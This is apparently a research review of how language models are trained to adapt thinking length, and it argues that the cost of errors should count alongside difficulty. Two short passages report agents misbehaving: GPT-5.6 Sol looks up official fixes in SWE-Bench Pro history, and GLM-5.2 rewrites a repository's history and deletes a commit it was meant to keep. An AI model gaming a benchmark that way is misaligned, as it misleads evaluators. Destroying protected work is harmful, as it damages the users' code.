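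The problem with this scheme is that a single control token determines whether the model thinks, and its weight in training depends on the length of the response. GRPO averages its update over all the tokens in a response, so the control token gets 1/10,000 of the weight in a 10,000-token response but 1/500 in a 500-token one. Fang and colleagues instead fix the control token's weight at 1/1000. Their trained model thought on every AIME problem, 52% of MATH-500 problems and 13% of GSM8K problems. On MATH-500, tokens fell from 5,675 to 2,555 and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 81.8%.

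Fang and colleagues say the choice should depend on the complexity of the question, the ability of the model, and the user's tolerance for losing some accuracy for speed. Stakes could affect that tolerance, since a user deleting a table would presumably tolerate less. But the reward represents tolerance as γ, which is the same for every question, and every wrong answer scores −1.

*AdaCoT* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, also uses reinforcement learning to train a model to decide whether to reason before it answers. Lyu and colleagues group it with AdaptThink and Thinkless as a method that switches between two modes. The team says it aims for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy could reduce thinking further without lowering quality.

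### Several budgets at once

An all-or-nothing choice about thinking is crude. A uniform penalty on length rewards short responses to every question, so the model gradually stops producing long ones and can no longer learn where they help. Lyu and colleagues call this a collapse of the exploration space. To prevent it, they train the model at several lengths at once. For each question, the model writes 16 responses in four groups of four. The thinking in each group begins with a sentence that sets a limit for reaching the answer, which is 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 2,560 tokens depending on the group.

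The reward depends on the group's budget b. A correct answer that stays within the budget earns

β · cos(π · b / (2 · L_max))

where β is a scaling factor and L_max is the longest response allowed. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is what Lyu and colleagues used in training, a correct answer of 400 tokens earns 0.98β in the 512-token group and only 0.56β in the 2,560-token group. This teaches the model to prefer the small budget when a small budget is enough. A correct answer that runs over its budget earns a cosine of its actual length, minus a penalty in proportion to the overrun. For a long answer the overrun is smallest in the largest group, so long solutions keep a place where they score reasonably well. Wrong answers earn 0 in every group.

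After training, the model decides how long to think without being given a budget. Averaged over four maths benchmarks, it used 3,120 tokens, compared with 7,921 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model it started from, and its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.4%. It used 670 tokens per problem on GSM8K and 5,606 on AIME 2025.

Lyu and colleagues also ran GRPO with a plain cosine penalty on length, from a different starting model. MATH500 answers shrank to 478 tokens and accuracy dropped to 77.6%, while training with the four budgets gave 1,818 tokens and 86.2%. On AIME 2025 the two runs scored 23.3% and 31.1%, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the gap is two or three problems and the MATH500 result is better evidence of the collapse. The maximum reward varies with the budget but not with the consequences of a wrong answer.

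### Why training drifts to one extreme

Work from 2026 concentrates on keeping this kind of training stable. Training can drift toward constant thinking or toward none.

The drift toward thinking doesn't require a reward for length. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) suggests that the advantages GRPO assigns may cause it. The paper uses the original model to judge how closely each response resembles the writing of its thinking mode. Correct answers resembled it more when they had larger advantages, and wrong answers did when they had smaller penalties. A single update with the full GRPO signal moved the model toward thinking mode by 0.0075 on the paper's measure. Using only correct answers moved it in the same direction by 0.0072, and using only wrong answers by 0.0057. These are small numbers from one probe, though training repeats the update hundreds of times.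 If the explanation holds, the reasoning that leaks into hybrid models' direct answers may come partly from rewarding correct answers.

A length penalty pushes models toward shorter responses, sometimes much more strongly than the trainer intended. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the way GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose a group contains four correct answers, two short ones that score 1 and two long ones that score 0.9. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones get −1. Two right answers scoring 1 and two wrong answers scoring 0 would get the same advantages. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a small length penalty can count as much as a wrong answer, and the update makes correct long answers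 less likely.

Xu and colleagues first compute the advantage from correctness alone, so a correct answer's advantage is never negative. Only then do they add a small bonus δ for answers that are both correct and short. They also correct GRPO's bias against the tokens of long answers, which Thinkless corrects only for the control token. They weight each response by its length to the power −β, where β = 1 reproduces GRPO and β = 0 gives every token equal weight. They boost the control token separately.

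The new method, AdaptThink and Thinkless were each trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. All three cut response length by 40–44% relative to a version that always thinks. AdaptThink matched that version's accuracy, Thinkless was half a point below it, and the new method was 3.6 points above it. The new method's more stable training therefore mainly improved accuracy, while its token savings were about the same as those of the older methods.

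*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each response into chunks and measures how much each chunk raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. Most chunks add little or nothing, and only about 4% make a large difference. When a response is longer than the median correct response to the same question, the method divides a penalty among its chunks, with most of it going to those that added least. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way used 64.3% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%.

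This is a sensible way to remove padding from a maths solution, but it could discourage an agent from making useful checks. If a model already favours the right answer, a chunk that double-checks it adds almost no probability to that answer, so this method would penalise the chunk heavily whenever the response ran long. Similarly, a check before a deletion nearly always confirms what the agent was about to do, and its value lies in the rare case where it doesn't.

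### The same 40,000 maths problems

Six of these methods (L1, AdaptThink, Thinkless, the budget tiers and the two from 2026) use the same dataset for reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. Zhang and colleagues explain that maths is generally preferred because the data are easy to obtain and a program can check the answers reliably.

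Every wrong answer in a collection like this does the same harm, so a reward of 0 for every error is accurate for the training data. None of the six rewards weights errors by severity, which would have required tasks whose failures differ in severity and someone to grade them. The rewards do weight length in various ways, because the designers could measure it.

AdaptThink's only evidence on how such a model generalises beyond maths is a test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The trained models skipped thinking on about 16% of those questions, compared with more than three quarters of those in MATH500. One explanation is that MMLU is hard for small models. Another is that a model trained to skip thinking on familiar maths problems falls back on thinking when a task looks unfamiliar. In that case, it might also think before deleting a database table, but because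 the task is unfamiliar rather than because the table is valuable. An agent later trained on thousands of routine database tasks would lose that protection.

### Deciding at every step of an agent's task

Training agents to decide how long to think is harder because they are scored only at the end of a task. If an agent takes thirty steps and succeeds, GRPO gives the same advantage to all thirty, including those where the agent thought far too long.

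*Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents CogRouter, a system developed at Tencent in which an agent begins each step by picking one of four depths of thought. An instinctive response involves no reasoning. Situational awareness covers the current state and the available actions. Experience integration adds the goal and a review of what has happened so far. Strategic planning compares several possible actions by simulating their consequences. In the first stage of training, the model learns all four from successful runs by GPT-4o, with the depth at each step drawn at random so that the model doesn't develop an early preference.

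The second stage is reinforcement learning that assigns credit to individual steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it completes the task in the required format and 0 otherwise. For each step of a successful task, the method keeps the action fixed, generates thinking at all four depths, and measures how confidently the model predicts the action after each one. It then divides the step's share of the advantage among the four depths, giving the most to the depth that produced the most confidence. The reward doesn't penalize length, but short thinking still gets the most credit whenever deeper thinking doesn't make the model more confident in the action.

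Both test environments are text simulations. ALFWorld has household chores, such as heating or cleaning an object, and ScienceWorld has elementary science tasks. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, except those for OpenAI's o3, which had no extra training.

| Method | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld success | Tokens per task, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74.0% | 54.0% | 4,738 |
| AdaptThink | 81.5% | 44.5% | 1,343 |
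| GRPO | 83.5% | 53.0% | 4,367 |
| CogRouter | 92.5% | 72.0% | 1,641 |

Ordinary GRPO and CogRouter started from the same balanced model, but after training, GRPO used strategic planning on 76.8% of ALFWorld steps and CogRouter on 12.3%. CogRouter responded instinctively on 55.0%. AdaptThink used the least compute but did poorly on ScienceWorld. Yang, Ye and colleagues attribute this to its bonus, which applies to the whole task and so encourages the model to skip thinking equally at every step.

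CogRouter's credit rule has two features that matter for dangerous steps. First, it uses confidence in an action to measure how well the thinking leads up to it. Thinking that seriously considers reasons against a deletion will tend to make the deletion less predictable, so it earns less credit than thinking that goes straight to the command, even when both end in the same correct action. Second, it rescales the four depths' confidence values before comparing them. If one depth stands out and the others tie, that depth gets about 95% of the credit, however small its lead. When all four depths are almost certain of the action, the choice of depth may therefore depend on very small differences.

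On ScienceWorld, the trained agent uses strategic planning in 21.9% of steps at the start of a task and 6.8% later, while instinctive responses reach 94.8% by the end. This pattern suits tasks that start with exploration and finish with a simple action. Many real tasks finish with an action that is hard to undo, such as sending a payment or releasing code. Neither training environment contains a step like that, and a failed task scores 0 whatever the agent did along the way.

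In *ARES*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a small separate router model to choose low, medium or high effort before each of an agent's steps, leaving the agent itself unchanged. The agent is OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, and the router is Qwen3-1.7B. To label the training data, they replay each step of successful runs three times at each effort level. The label is the lowest effort that reproduces the correct action all three times. They labelled 43,358 steps from customer-service tasks this way, more than half of them as low.

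Three trials are a weak test for rare errors. A step that low effort gets wrong once in a hundred attempts passes all three trials 97% of the time, and a step it gets wrong once in ten still passes 73% of the time. This hardly matters for an ordinary lookup, since the agent can usually try again.

Reinforcement learning then refines the router on the customer-service benchmark TAU-Bench, which covers retail and airline requests. A successful task earns 5 points minus the average effort penalty of its steps, where each step's penalty is 0.2 for low effort, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. A failed task earns nothing, and badly formatted choices are penalized separately. Each table cell gives the success rate and total thinking tokens in thousands. The two TAU-Bench rows show the router after reinforcement learning, and the other two show it after supervised training only.

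| Benchmark | Always medium | Always high | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench, retail | 47.3%, 137 | 54.8%, 1,007 | 58.5%, 476 |
| TAU-Bench, airline | 42.0%, 98 | 38.0%, 873 | 42.0%, 133 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 34.0%, 538 | 42.7%, 1,841 | 41.3%, 1,071 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 42.6%, 538 | 45.0%, 2,763 | 46.5%, 1,512 |

ARES roughly matches or beats constant high effort with far fewer tokens. But on the airline tasks, constant medium effort did as well as ARES with even fewer tokens, so a router adds little when one fixed setting suits the whole workload.

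The reward also determines how much failure is worth accepting for lower effort. A success earns 4 points with high effort throughout and 4.8 with low effort throughout. If high effort always succeeded, the router would still earn more on average with low effort as long as it failed less than one time in six. For a single step in a ten-step task, low effort is the better choice only if it reduces the chance of success by less than about 2%, so the 99% deletion is still a low-effort step.

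Errors in TAU-Bench clearly differ in severity, unlike errors in the maths problems. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database, and the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. An agent earns 0 whether it cancels the wrong passenger's flight or gives up without doing anything, because the final database is wrong in both cases.

The ARES prompt for web tasks does refer to stakes, telling the router to choose low effort "if the next step is straightforward and the risk is low". But the labels record only whether low effort reproduced the action, so fine-tuning gives the router no examples of what risk means. On WebArena, the trained router used high effort most often for revising a plan and for going back to an earlier page. Yang, Hou and colleagues describe these steps as high-stakes error correction, meaning that the task's success depends on them, though going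 back a page is among the easiest actions to undo.

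## How closely does thinking length follow difficulty in practice?

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their models as thinking longer about more complex requests, and training methods such as AdaptThink reward a model for skipping thinking when it would help little. Several groups have measured how closely models' behaviour matches the companies' description. An agent that slows down before a risky step only if the step seems difficult at least needs to recognise difficulty reliably.

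### Longer thinking on harder problems

Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When2Think*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the DeepScaleR maths problems, with a reward that penalises length more on problems the original model usually solves. On MATH-500, the trained model used thinking on about 20% of the easiest problems (level 1) and more than 70% of the hardest (level 5), and the share rose with each level.

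Response length rose too. The table gives average tokens per response for five models of the same size. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct is a maths model with no thinking phase.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning model | 1,199 | 1,724 | 2,530 | 4,006 | 6,830 |
| When2Think | 619 | 862 | 1,447 | 2,277 | 4,554 |
| AdaptThink | 512 | 510 | 1,029 | 1,477 | 2,525 |
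| Thinkless | 1,374 | 1,867 | 2,669 | 3,837 | 5,668 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | 346 | 422 | 499 | 644 | 774 |

When2Think used 7.4 times as many tokens at difficulty level 5 as at level 1. The original model already used 5.7 times as many, so most of the pattern existed before the adaptive training. The training cut tokens by 48% at level 1 and 33% at level 5, while accuracy rose by 3.7 points at level 1 and stayed about the same at level 5. AdaptThink cut tokens much more at level 5, but its accuracy there was 5.8 points below the original model's. Shim and colleagues describe Thinkless's computation as nearly constant across levels, but its token count rises fourfold in their measurements.

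A model might write more about harder problems without being trained to, for at least two reasons. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions, and even Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct doubles its output between level 1 and level 5. Models also keep going when they are failing. The lengths of When2Think's wrong answers after thinking had a long tail that reached the length limit. Some of the extra length at level 5 is therefore unsuccessful search, which a token count can't separate from useful work.

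The choice to skip thinking is a cleaner test, because the model makes it before starting the problem. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad maths problems, When2Think skipped thinking on 14.7% of problems. It solved 90.5% of those within three attempts, compared with 57.5% of the problems it thought about, so the problems it treated as easy were easier for it. Thinkless skipped thinking on 4% of problems and solved 59.4% of those, compared with 63.6% of the rest, so its choices were almost unrelated to difficulty.

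Larger commercial models show the same tendency on a different kind of problem. In *MME-Reasoning*, Yuan, Peng and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,188 logic questions with images, such as sudoku grids, mazes and chess positions, and graded them easy, medium or hard. From easy to hard questions, average output grew by up to 5,000 tokens for OpenAI's o4-mini and up to 3,000 for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, both of which have a thinking phase. It grew by no more than 300 for the chat models GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Length tracked difficulty much less closely on single questions. On one chess puzzle that asks for checkmate in a single move, o4-mini wrote as many as 24,600 tokens and returned to the same line of reasoning up to seven times.

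When2Think follows difficulty less well outside maths. Shim and colleagues tested it on 1,300 questions from 13 disciplines, including law, history and biology, which they sorted into easy, medium and hard using the average accuracy of ten strong models. The share of questions on which it thought was only 4 percentage points lower than the original model's for easy questions and 0.4 points lower for hard ones, so it rarely skipped thinking where the original model would have thought. It used fewer tokens overall, but the reduction was smallest on easy questions, at 8%, compared with 15% on medium questions and 16% on hard ones. These figures imply average lengths of about 2,900, 4,300 and 4,400 tokens, so medium and hard questions got nearly the same amount of thinking. Accuracy rose in all three groups despite the shorter responses.

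### Where extra length changes the answer

Even if thinking length followed difficulty perfectly, much of the thinking could be wasted, because the hardest problems may gain nothing from it. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions on which length matters. They sampled 64 responses to every question in GSM8K and MATH500 from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured the length of each response relative to the average length of correct responses to the same question. They then plotted accuracy against this relative length separately for hard questions (which the model solved at most 25% of the time), partly solvable questions (25% to 75%) and easy questions (more than 75%).

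Length made a clear difference only for the partly solvable questions. On those, accuracy was highest when a response was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and it fell when the response was much shorter or much longer. Accuracy on easy questions was high at nearly every length, dropping a little for the longest responses, while accuracy on hard questions was low at every length.

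Few of the 500 MATH500 questions are partly solvable. Subtracting the other two groups leaves 36 for the smallest model, 20 for the middle one and 23 for the largest. The largest model solved 357 questions on every one of its 64 attempts.

Some of this result follows from how the researchers formed the groups. If a model solves a question less than a quarter of the time, its accuracy can't be high at most lengths, and if it solves a question 98% of the time, there is little room for length to matter. The study also didn't control how long the models thought, so some responses were longer by chance or because the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The comparison therefore can't show how much a budget far above the models' 16,384 tokens would improve accuracy on hard questions.

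He, Zhou and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a training experiment. They compared the shorter and longer halves of the model's responses to each question and rewarded the length of whichever half was more accurate, whereas two existing methods, ALP and DAST, adjust the reward for length to the question's difficulty. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four maths benchmarks.

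| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| DAST | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| ALP | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| Reward for the more accurate length | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Difficulty was a usable guide to thinking length for ALP, which beat the original model with a third fewer tokens, but a poor guide for DAST. Setting length by its measured benefit worked better than either method, though it beat ALP by only 2.5 points.

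The flat result for easy questions is weak evidence about rare errors. If a model gets a question wrong 1% of the time, 64 samples have a 53% chance of containing no wrong answers, so an experiment of this size can't show whether longer thinking would reduce the error rate to 0.1%.

### One budget for six problems

A model that recognises where thinking helps should also be able to divide a limited budget among several tasks. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models six problems at once, with 50 of these contests each in maths, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. Each contest had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order. The difficulty grades came from how much three reference models wrote about each problem. Every correct answer earned one point. The shared budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit,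 measured in output tokens in one version of the test and in tool actions in the other.

The researchers ran each problem on its own at a range of budgets, five times at each. From these runs they calculated the score the model could have reached by dividing the same total budget in the best possible way. This score was higher than the model's actual score in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and version, and equal in the other. Without tools, the actual score was lower by an average of 1.16 correct answers out of six.

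That gap overstates how badly the models allocate. The best division depends on results that no model has in advance, and choosing the highest of many estimates, each from only five runs, favours budgets that did well by chance. An equal split needs no such foresight. With the 80% budget and no tools, it outscored the models' own division in four cases out of six (all except Tencent's Hy-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5), though the paper's abstract gives the number as three. Even this comparison is biased towards the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget, while a model in the contest has one attempt.

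The effect of order doesn't depend on any of these reconstructions. Without tools, all six models were less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, although the order was random. With the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. The models allocated tokens partly by position, which is unrelated to difficulty or benefit. If an agent used its token budget this way on a long task, it would have the least left for the final steps, which are often the hardest to undo. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test this, and all their problems were worth the same.

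Tools let the models check how much they had used and change strategy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 substantively changed strategy in response to new evidence in 38.5% to 63.4% of their runs, while Tencent's Hy-3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

Under the tighter budget, the researchers tested a fixed rule that required the agent to attempt every problem once before using more of the budget on any of them. The rule improved the programming scores of all three models tested, raising DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 2.60 to 4.10. The researchers think this is because compiling and testing code gives an agent feedback on which problems deserve more work. In maths, however, GLM-5.2's score fell from 4.48 to 4.04.

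### What a higher effort level buys

An effort setting usually applies to a whole task, so its value depends on how the model uses the extra thinking it allows. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, at different effort levels with the same tasks, prompts and harness. The benchmarks were the 2026 AIME exams, GPQA, Terminal-Bench (tasks at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects). Each model made ten attempts at every AIME problem and four at every GPQA question, but only one at each Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro task per level.

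Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, every model failed at its highest level on at least one task it had solved at its lowest. At xhigh, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. On GPQA, the model Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but it failed all four attempts at five questions it had solved at low.

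Chance could explain many of these losses. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both levels, there is a 16% chance that it will succeed in a single run at the lower level and fail at the higher one. In a separate check with four runs per task, Sun and colleagues found that such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict. The losses therefore don't establish that high effort makes particular tasks harder, but a user who pays for more effort and runs the task once may still get a failure where lower effort would have succeeded.

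The evidence on cost is firmer because it covers only tasks that a model solved at every effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased, and its average number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4. If models adjusted fully to difficulty, a higher level would add little to the cost of these tasks. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget that adjusts to difficulty. This is compatible with OpenAI's statement that its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks within any level, since token use on both simple and hard tasks can still grow with the level.

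Switching reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 model calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning. The developer pays to resend a growing history with each extra call.

Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, though often where the check made no difference. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, its average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the number rose only from 4.3 to 5.5.

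Higher effort also led to more searching for existing answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, a project's stored history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of the apparent benefit of more thinking had come from looking up the answer.

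In one of the failed runs, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository at maximum effort. It did more checking than in its lower-effort run, which passed, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved set of changes) that it was supposed to preserve. The extra checking didn't prevent the damage in this case, but a single pair of runs is weak evidence of how often this happens.

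A model that could judge difficulty in advance could choose its own effort level. Sun and colleagues had models choose from the task description alone, and found no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. A simpler procedure, which they call naive laddering, worked better. It starts at the lowest level and retries at the highest only if the first attempt fails an external check. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 88.6% of tasks with laddering and 83.0% with the highest effort throughout, and laddering cost 17.4% less. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 83.0% with laddering and 76.1% with the highest effort, and laddering cost 8.7% less.

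Some of this improvement must come from having a second attempt, whatever the effort level. The method also needs a reliable check and a task that the agent can safely repeat. A failed first attempt at a maths problem wastes only tokens and time, but a mistaken deletion may leave nothing to retry, so starting at low effort is a poor strategy for irreversible steps.

### The Claude Code default

Most users can't run such comparisons on their own work. Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something buyers can't tell whether they needed, even after using it. Many users therefore rely on the default.

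On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten response times. Users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. In its postmortem, Anthropic identified two other causes of the trouble, so the episode can't show how much came from shorter thinking.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive, because waiting can be expensive. Sun and colleagues valued users' waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage. On that basis, waiting made up more than 80% of the estimated total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. The estimate assumes that people do nothing else while an agent works, which is often untrue, but it explains why a developer might accept slightly worse results to get them faster.

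## How much thinking would be right if errors had different costs?

A model's thinking can closely track difficulty and still be the wrong length, because the right length also depends on how much time and computation thinking takes and how serious a mistake would be. Rational metareasoning, a theory used in artificial intelligence research since the 1980s, accounts for both. Under this theory, a reasoner should keep thinking only while the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the time and computation required.

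### Thinking as an action with a price

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, trace the idea of counting the cost of reasoning to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores that cost, from Type II, which includes it. *Learning to select computations* gives an exact definition of the value of a computation, which it credits to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The value is the expected improvement in the decision if the reasoner performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computations this involves. The reasoner can stop at any point and act on its current beliefs.

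Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied the theory to the board game Othello. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, refined the method. His program repeatedly carries out the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost. When no computation has a positive net value, it plays the move that looks best. He tested it against alpha-beta search, a standard method, set to look six moves ahead. The program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are weak evidence of which program plays better, but the sixtyfold difference in computation is too large to attribute to luck.

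Russell's program ignores any position that could not change which move looks best, since examining it would be worth nothing. Likewise, a check before a deletion has value only if it could change what the agent does. If the check has a 1% chance of revealing that the agent has the wrong table, and deleting the wrong table costs $50,000, the check is worth $500 on average.

### The best budget in a simple model

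A small model shows how much difference stakes make. Suppose that after n thousand thinking tokens, the chance of getting a task wrong is

e(n) = f + (e0 − f) · exp(−n/τ)

Here e0 is the error rate without thinking, and f is the floor, the error rate that remains however long the model thinks. The constant τ sets how quickly thinking helps. Every τ thousand tokens remove about 63% of the avoidable error that is left. If an error costs C dollars and a thousand tokens cost c dollars, the expected total cost is

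L(n) = C · e(n) + c · n

Thinking should continue until the next token costs as much as it saves, which is where the derivative of L is zero:

(C · (e0 − f) / τ) · exp(−n/τ) = c

Solving for n gives the best budget:

n* = τ · ln(C · (e0 − f) / (c · τ))

If the logarithm is negative, the best budget is zero.

This example uses τ = 1, f = 0 and c = $0.02, slightly more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's launch price. The first task is a hard puzzle where an error costs $5. The second is an easy but dangerous deletion. The last column shows the same deletion under a policy that assumes every error costs $5.

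| | Hard puzzle | Deletion | Deletion, assuming C = $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate without thinking | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Actual cost of an error | $5 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Thinking tokens | 4,600 | 10,100 | 900 |
| Cost of thinking | $0.09 | $0.20 | $0.02 |
| Error rate after thinking | 0.4% | 0.00004% | 0.4% |
| Expected loss from errors | $0.02 | $0.02 | $200 |

The easy deletion should get more than twice as much thinking as the hard puzzle. The policy that ignores stakes gives it a fifth as much, which saves 18 cents but leaves an expected loss of $200. Training rewards that count every error equally also ignore stakes.

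With f = 0, the error rate left at the best budget is cτ/C, which doesn't depend on how hard the task is. Under a policy with a single C, a model therefore thinks until every task reaches the same error rate, which is 0.4% in the table. This amounts to one confidence threshold for all tasks, much like what an effort level seems to apply.

Because C and difficulty are inside the same logarithm, each tenfold rise in stakes adds only 2,300 tokens, or about five cents. The puzzle is 40 times as likely to go wrong as the deletion, which adds 3,700 tokens to the puzzle's budget. An error in the deletion costs 10,000 times as much, which adds 9,200 tokens to the deletion's budget. Stakes can move the best budget further than difficulty can, because error rates cannot exceed 100% but the cost of an error has no upper limit.

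A policy that ignores stakes does worse when waiting time is counted. At the $33.54 an hour that Sun and colleagues used, and a speed of 100 tokens per second, a thousand tokens cost about nine cents of a person's time. Adding this to the token price reduces the best budgets to 2,900 tokens for the puzzle and 8,400 for the deletion. The policy that assumes an error costs $5 now gives the deletion no thinking, and the expected loss rises to $500.

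A task can also be too hard to be worth any thinking. If progress on the puzzle is so slow that τ is 50, the right budget is about 35,000 tokens. If τ is 100 or more, the right budget is zero, because the first thousand tokens cost at least as much as they save.

Real error curves are less regular than this one. He, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on some problems falls when a response runs much longer than the average correct one. For those problems, the best budget cannot go past the point where accuracy peaks, whatever the stakes. Thinking may also bring no benefit until it has gone on for some time, in which case a reasoner that valued each step as if it had to act immediately afterwards would stop too early. Russell and Wefald made this single-step assumption in their Othello program, though they showed that it does not hold in general.

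### How precisely the cost must be known

Nobody knows in advance that a particular deletion would cost exactly $50,000, but in the simple model, moderate errors in the estimate do little harm. If the policy underestimates the cost by a factor of ten, it spends five cents less on thinking but raises the expected loss from 2 cents to 20, so it does about 13 cents worse than the best policy. If it overestimates by a factor of ten, it does only about 3 cents worse. Serious harm comes from errors of many orders of magnitude, such as treating a $50,000 deletion like a $5 puzzle. A rough grading of actions would therefore capture most of the benefit, provided that doubtful cases tended to get the higher grade.

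Even a rough grading of the stakes requires knowing where the action takes place. In a study by He and colleagues, two language models rated, from 0 to 100, how severe the consequences of 100 software bugs would be in four settings. One model's average rating rose from 22.9 for a personal hobby project to 64.7 for a safety-critical industrial control system. The other's rose from 27.4 to 42.5. These are language models' judgements, and the size of the effect clearly depends on the model, but both rated the same bugs as more severe when the software mattered more.

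### When high stakes should not lengthen thinking

Setting f to zero greatly overstates what thinking can do, because it implies that 10,100 tokens would reduce the deletion's error rate to one in 2.5 million. If one deletion in a thousand instead goes wrong however long the model thinks, the best budget falls only slightly, to 10,000 tokens, but the expected loss is about $50, and more thinking cannot reduce it. A backup would lower the cost of the error, and asking for confirmation would give a person the chance to catch it.

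In the extreme case, f equals e0 and thinking cannot reduce the error. The best budget is then zero, whether the mistake would cost $5 or $50 million. For example, an agent may read in its notes that it is connected to the test database when it isn't, with nothing else in its context to contradict them. Reasoning about the notes will not reveal the mistake, but querying the database might.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, applies the metareasoning standard to gathering evidence and verifying results as well as to reasoning. It notes that these activities may affect the outside world, since a single tool call can both return information and carry out an action. An agent's check can therefore have stakes of its own. For example, an agent can safely find out which database it is connected to by running a read-only query, but not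 by trying a deletion.

Some real tasks seem to come close to this extreme. In an experiment by He and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to fix 80 software bugs with thinking budgets from 1,024 to 16,000 tokens. It fixed 10.0%, 6.4%, 10.0%, 15.0% and 10.0% of them, from the smallest budget to the largest. These differences amount to a handful of bugs, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But there is little sign that a sixteenfold larger budget helped, and a severe bug in this group would not have justified a larger budget.

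Higher stakes can also make the delay from thinking more harmful. The main example in Horvitz and colleagues' paper is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure, waiting increases the risk of cardiac arrest. If she isn't, an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of fatal pneumonia. The program can improve its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure by computing for longer, but the treatment becomes less useful in the meantime.

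The simple model can include this effect. Suppose that every thousand tokens of delay loses a fraction d of the stakes, so that the price of thinking is c + d · C. The best budget becomes

n* = τ · ln(C · (e0 − f) / ((c + d · C) · τ))

As C grows, this approaches τ · ln((e0 − f) / (d · τ)), which doesn't depend on C. With the deletion's 1% error rate and d at 0.01%, the budget never exceeds about 4,600 tokens, however high the stakes. If d is 1% or more, the agent should act immediately. An agent that must disconnect a server while an intruder copies data from it is in something like this position. Deletions usually aren't, because removing a table can almost always wait another minute.

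### Dividing a fixed budget among tasks

In these examples, each task receives as much thinking as it is worth. When a developer has a fixed amount of computation, tasks compete for it, and thinking more about one means thinking less about another. He and colleagues state the goal as minimising the total cost of errors within a budget B:

minimise Σ w_x · [1 − p(correct | x, T(x))], subject to Σ κ_T(x) ≤ B

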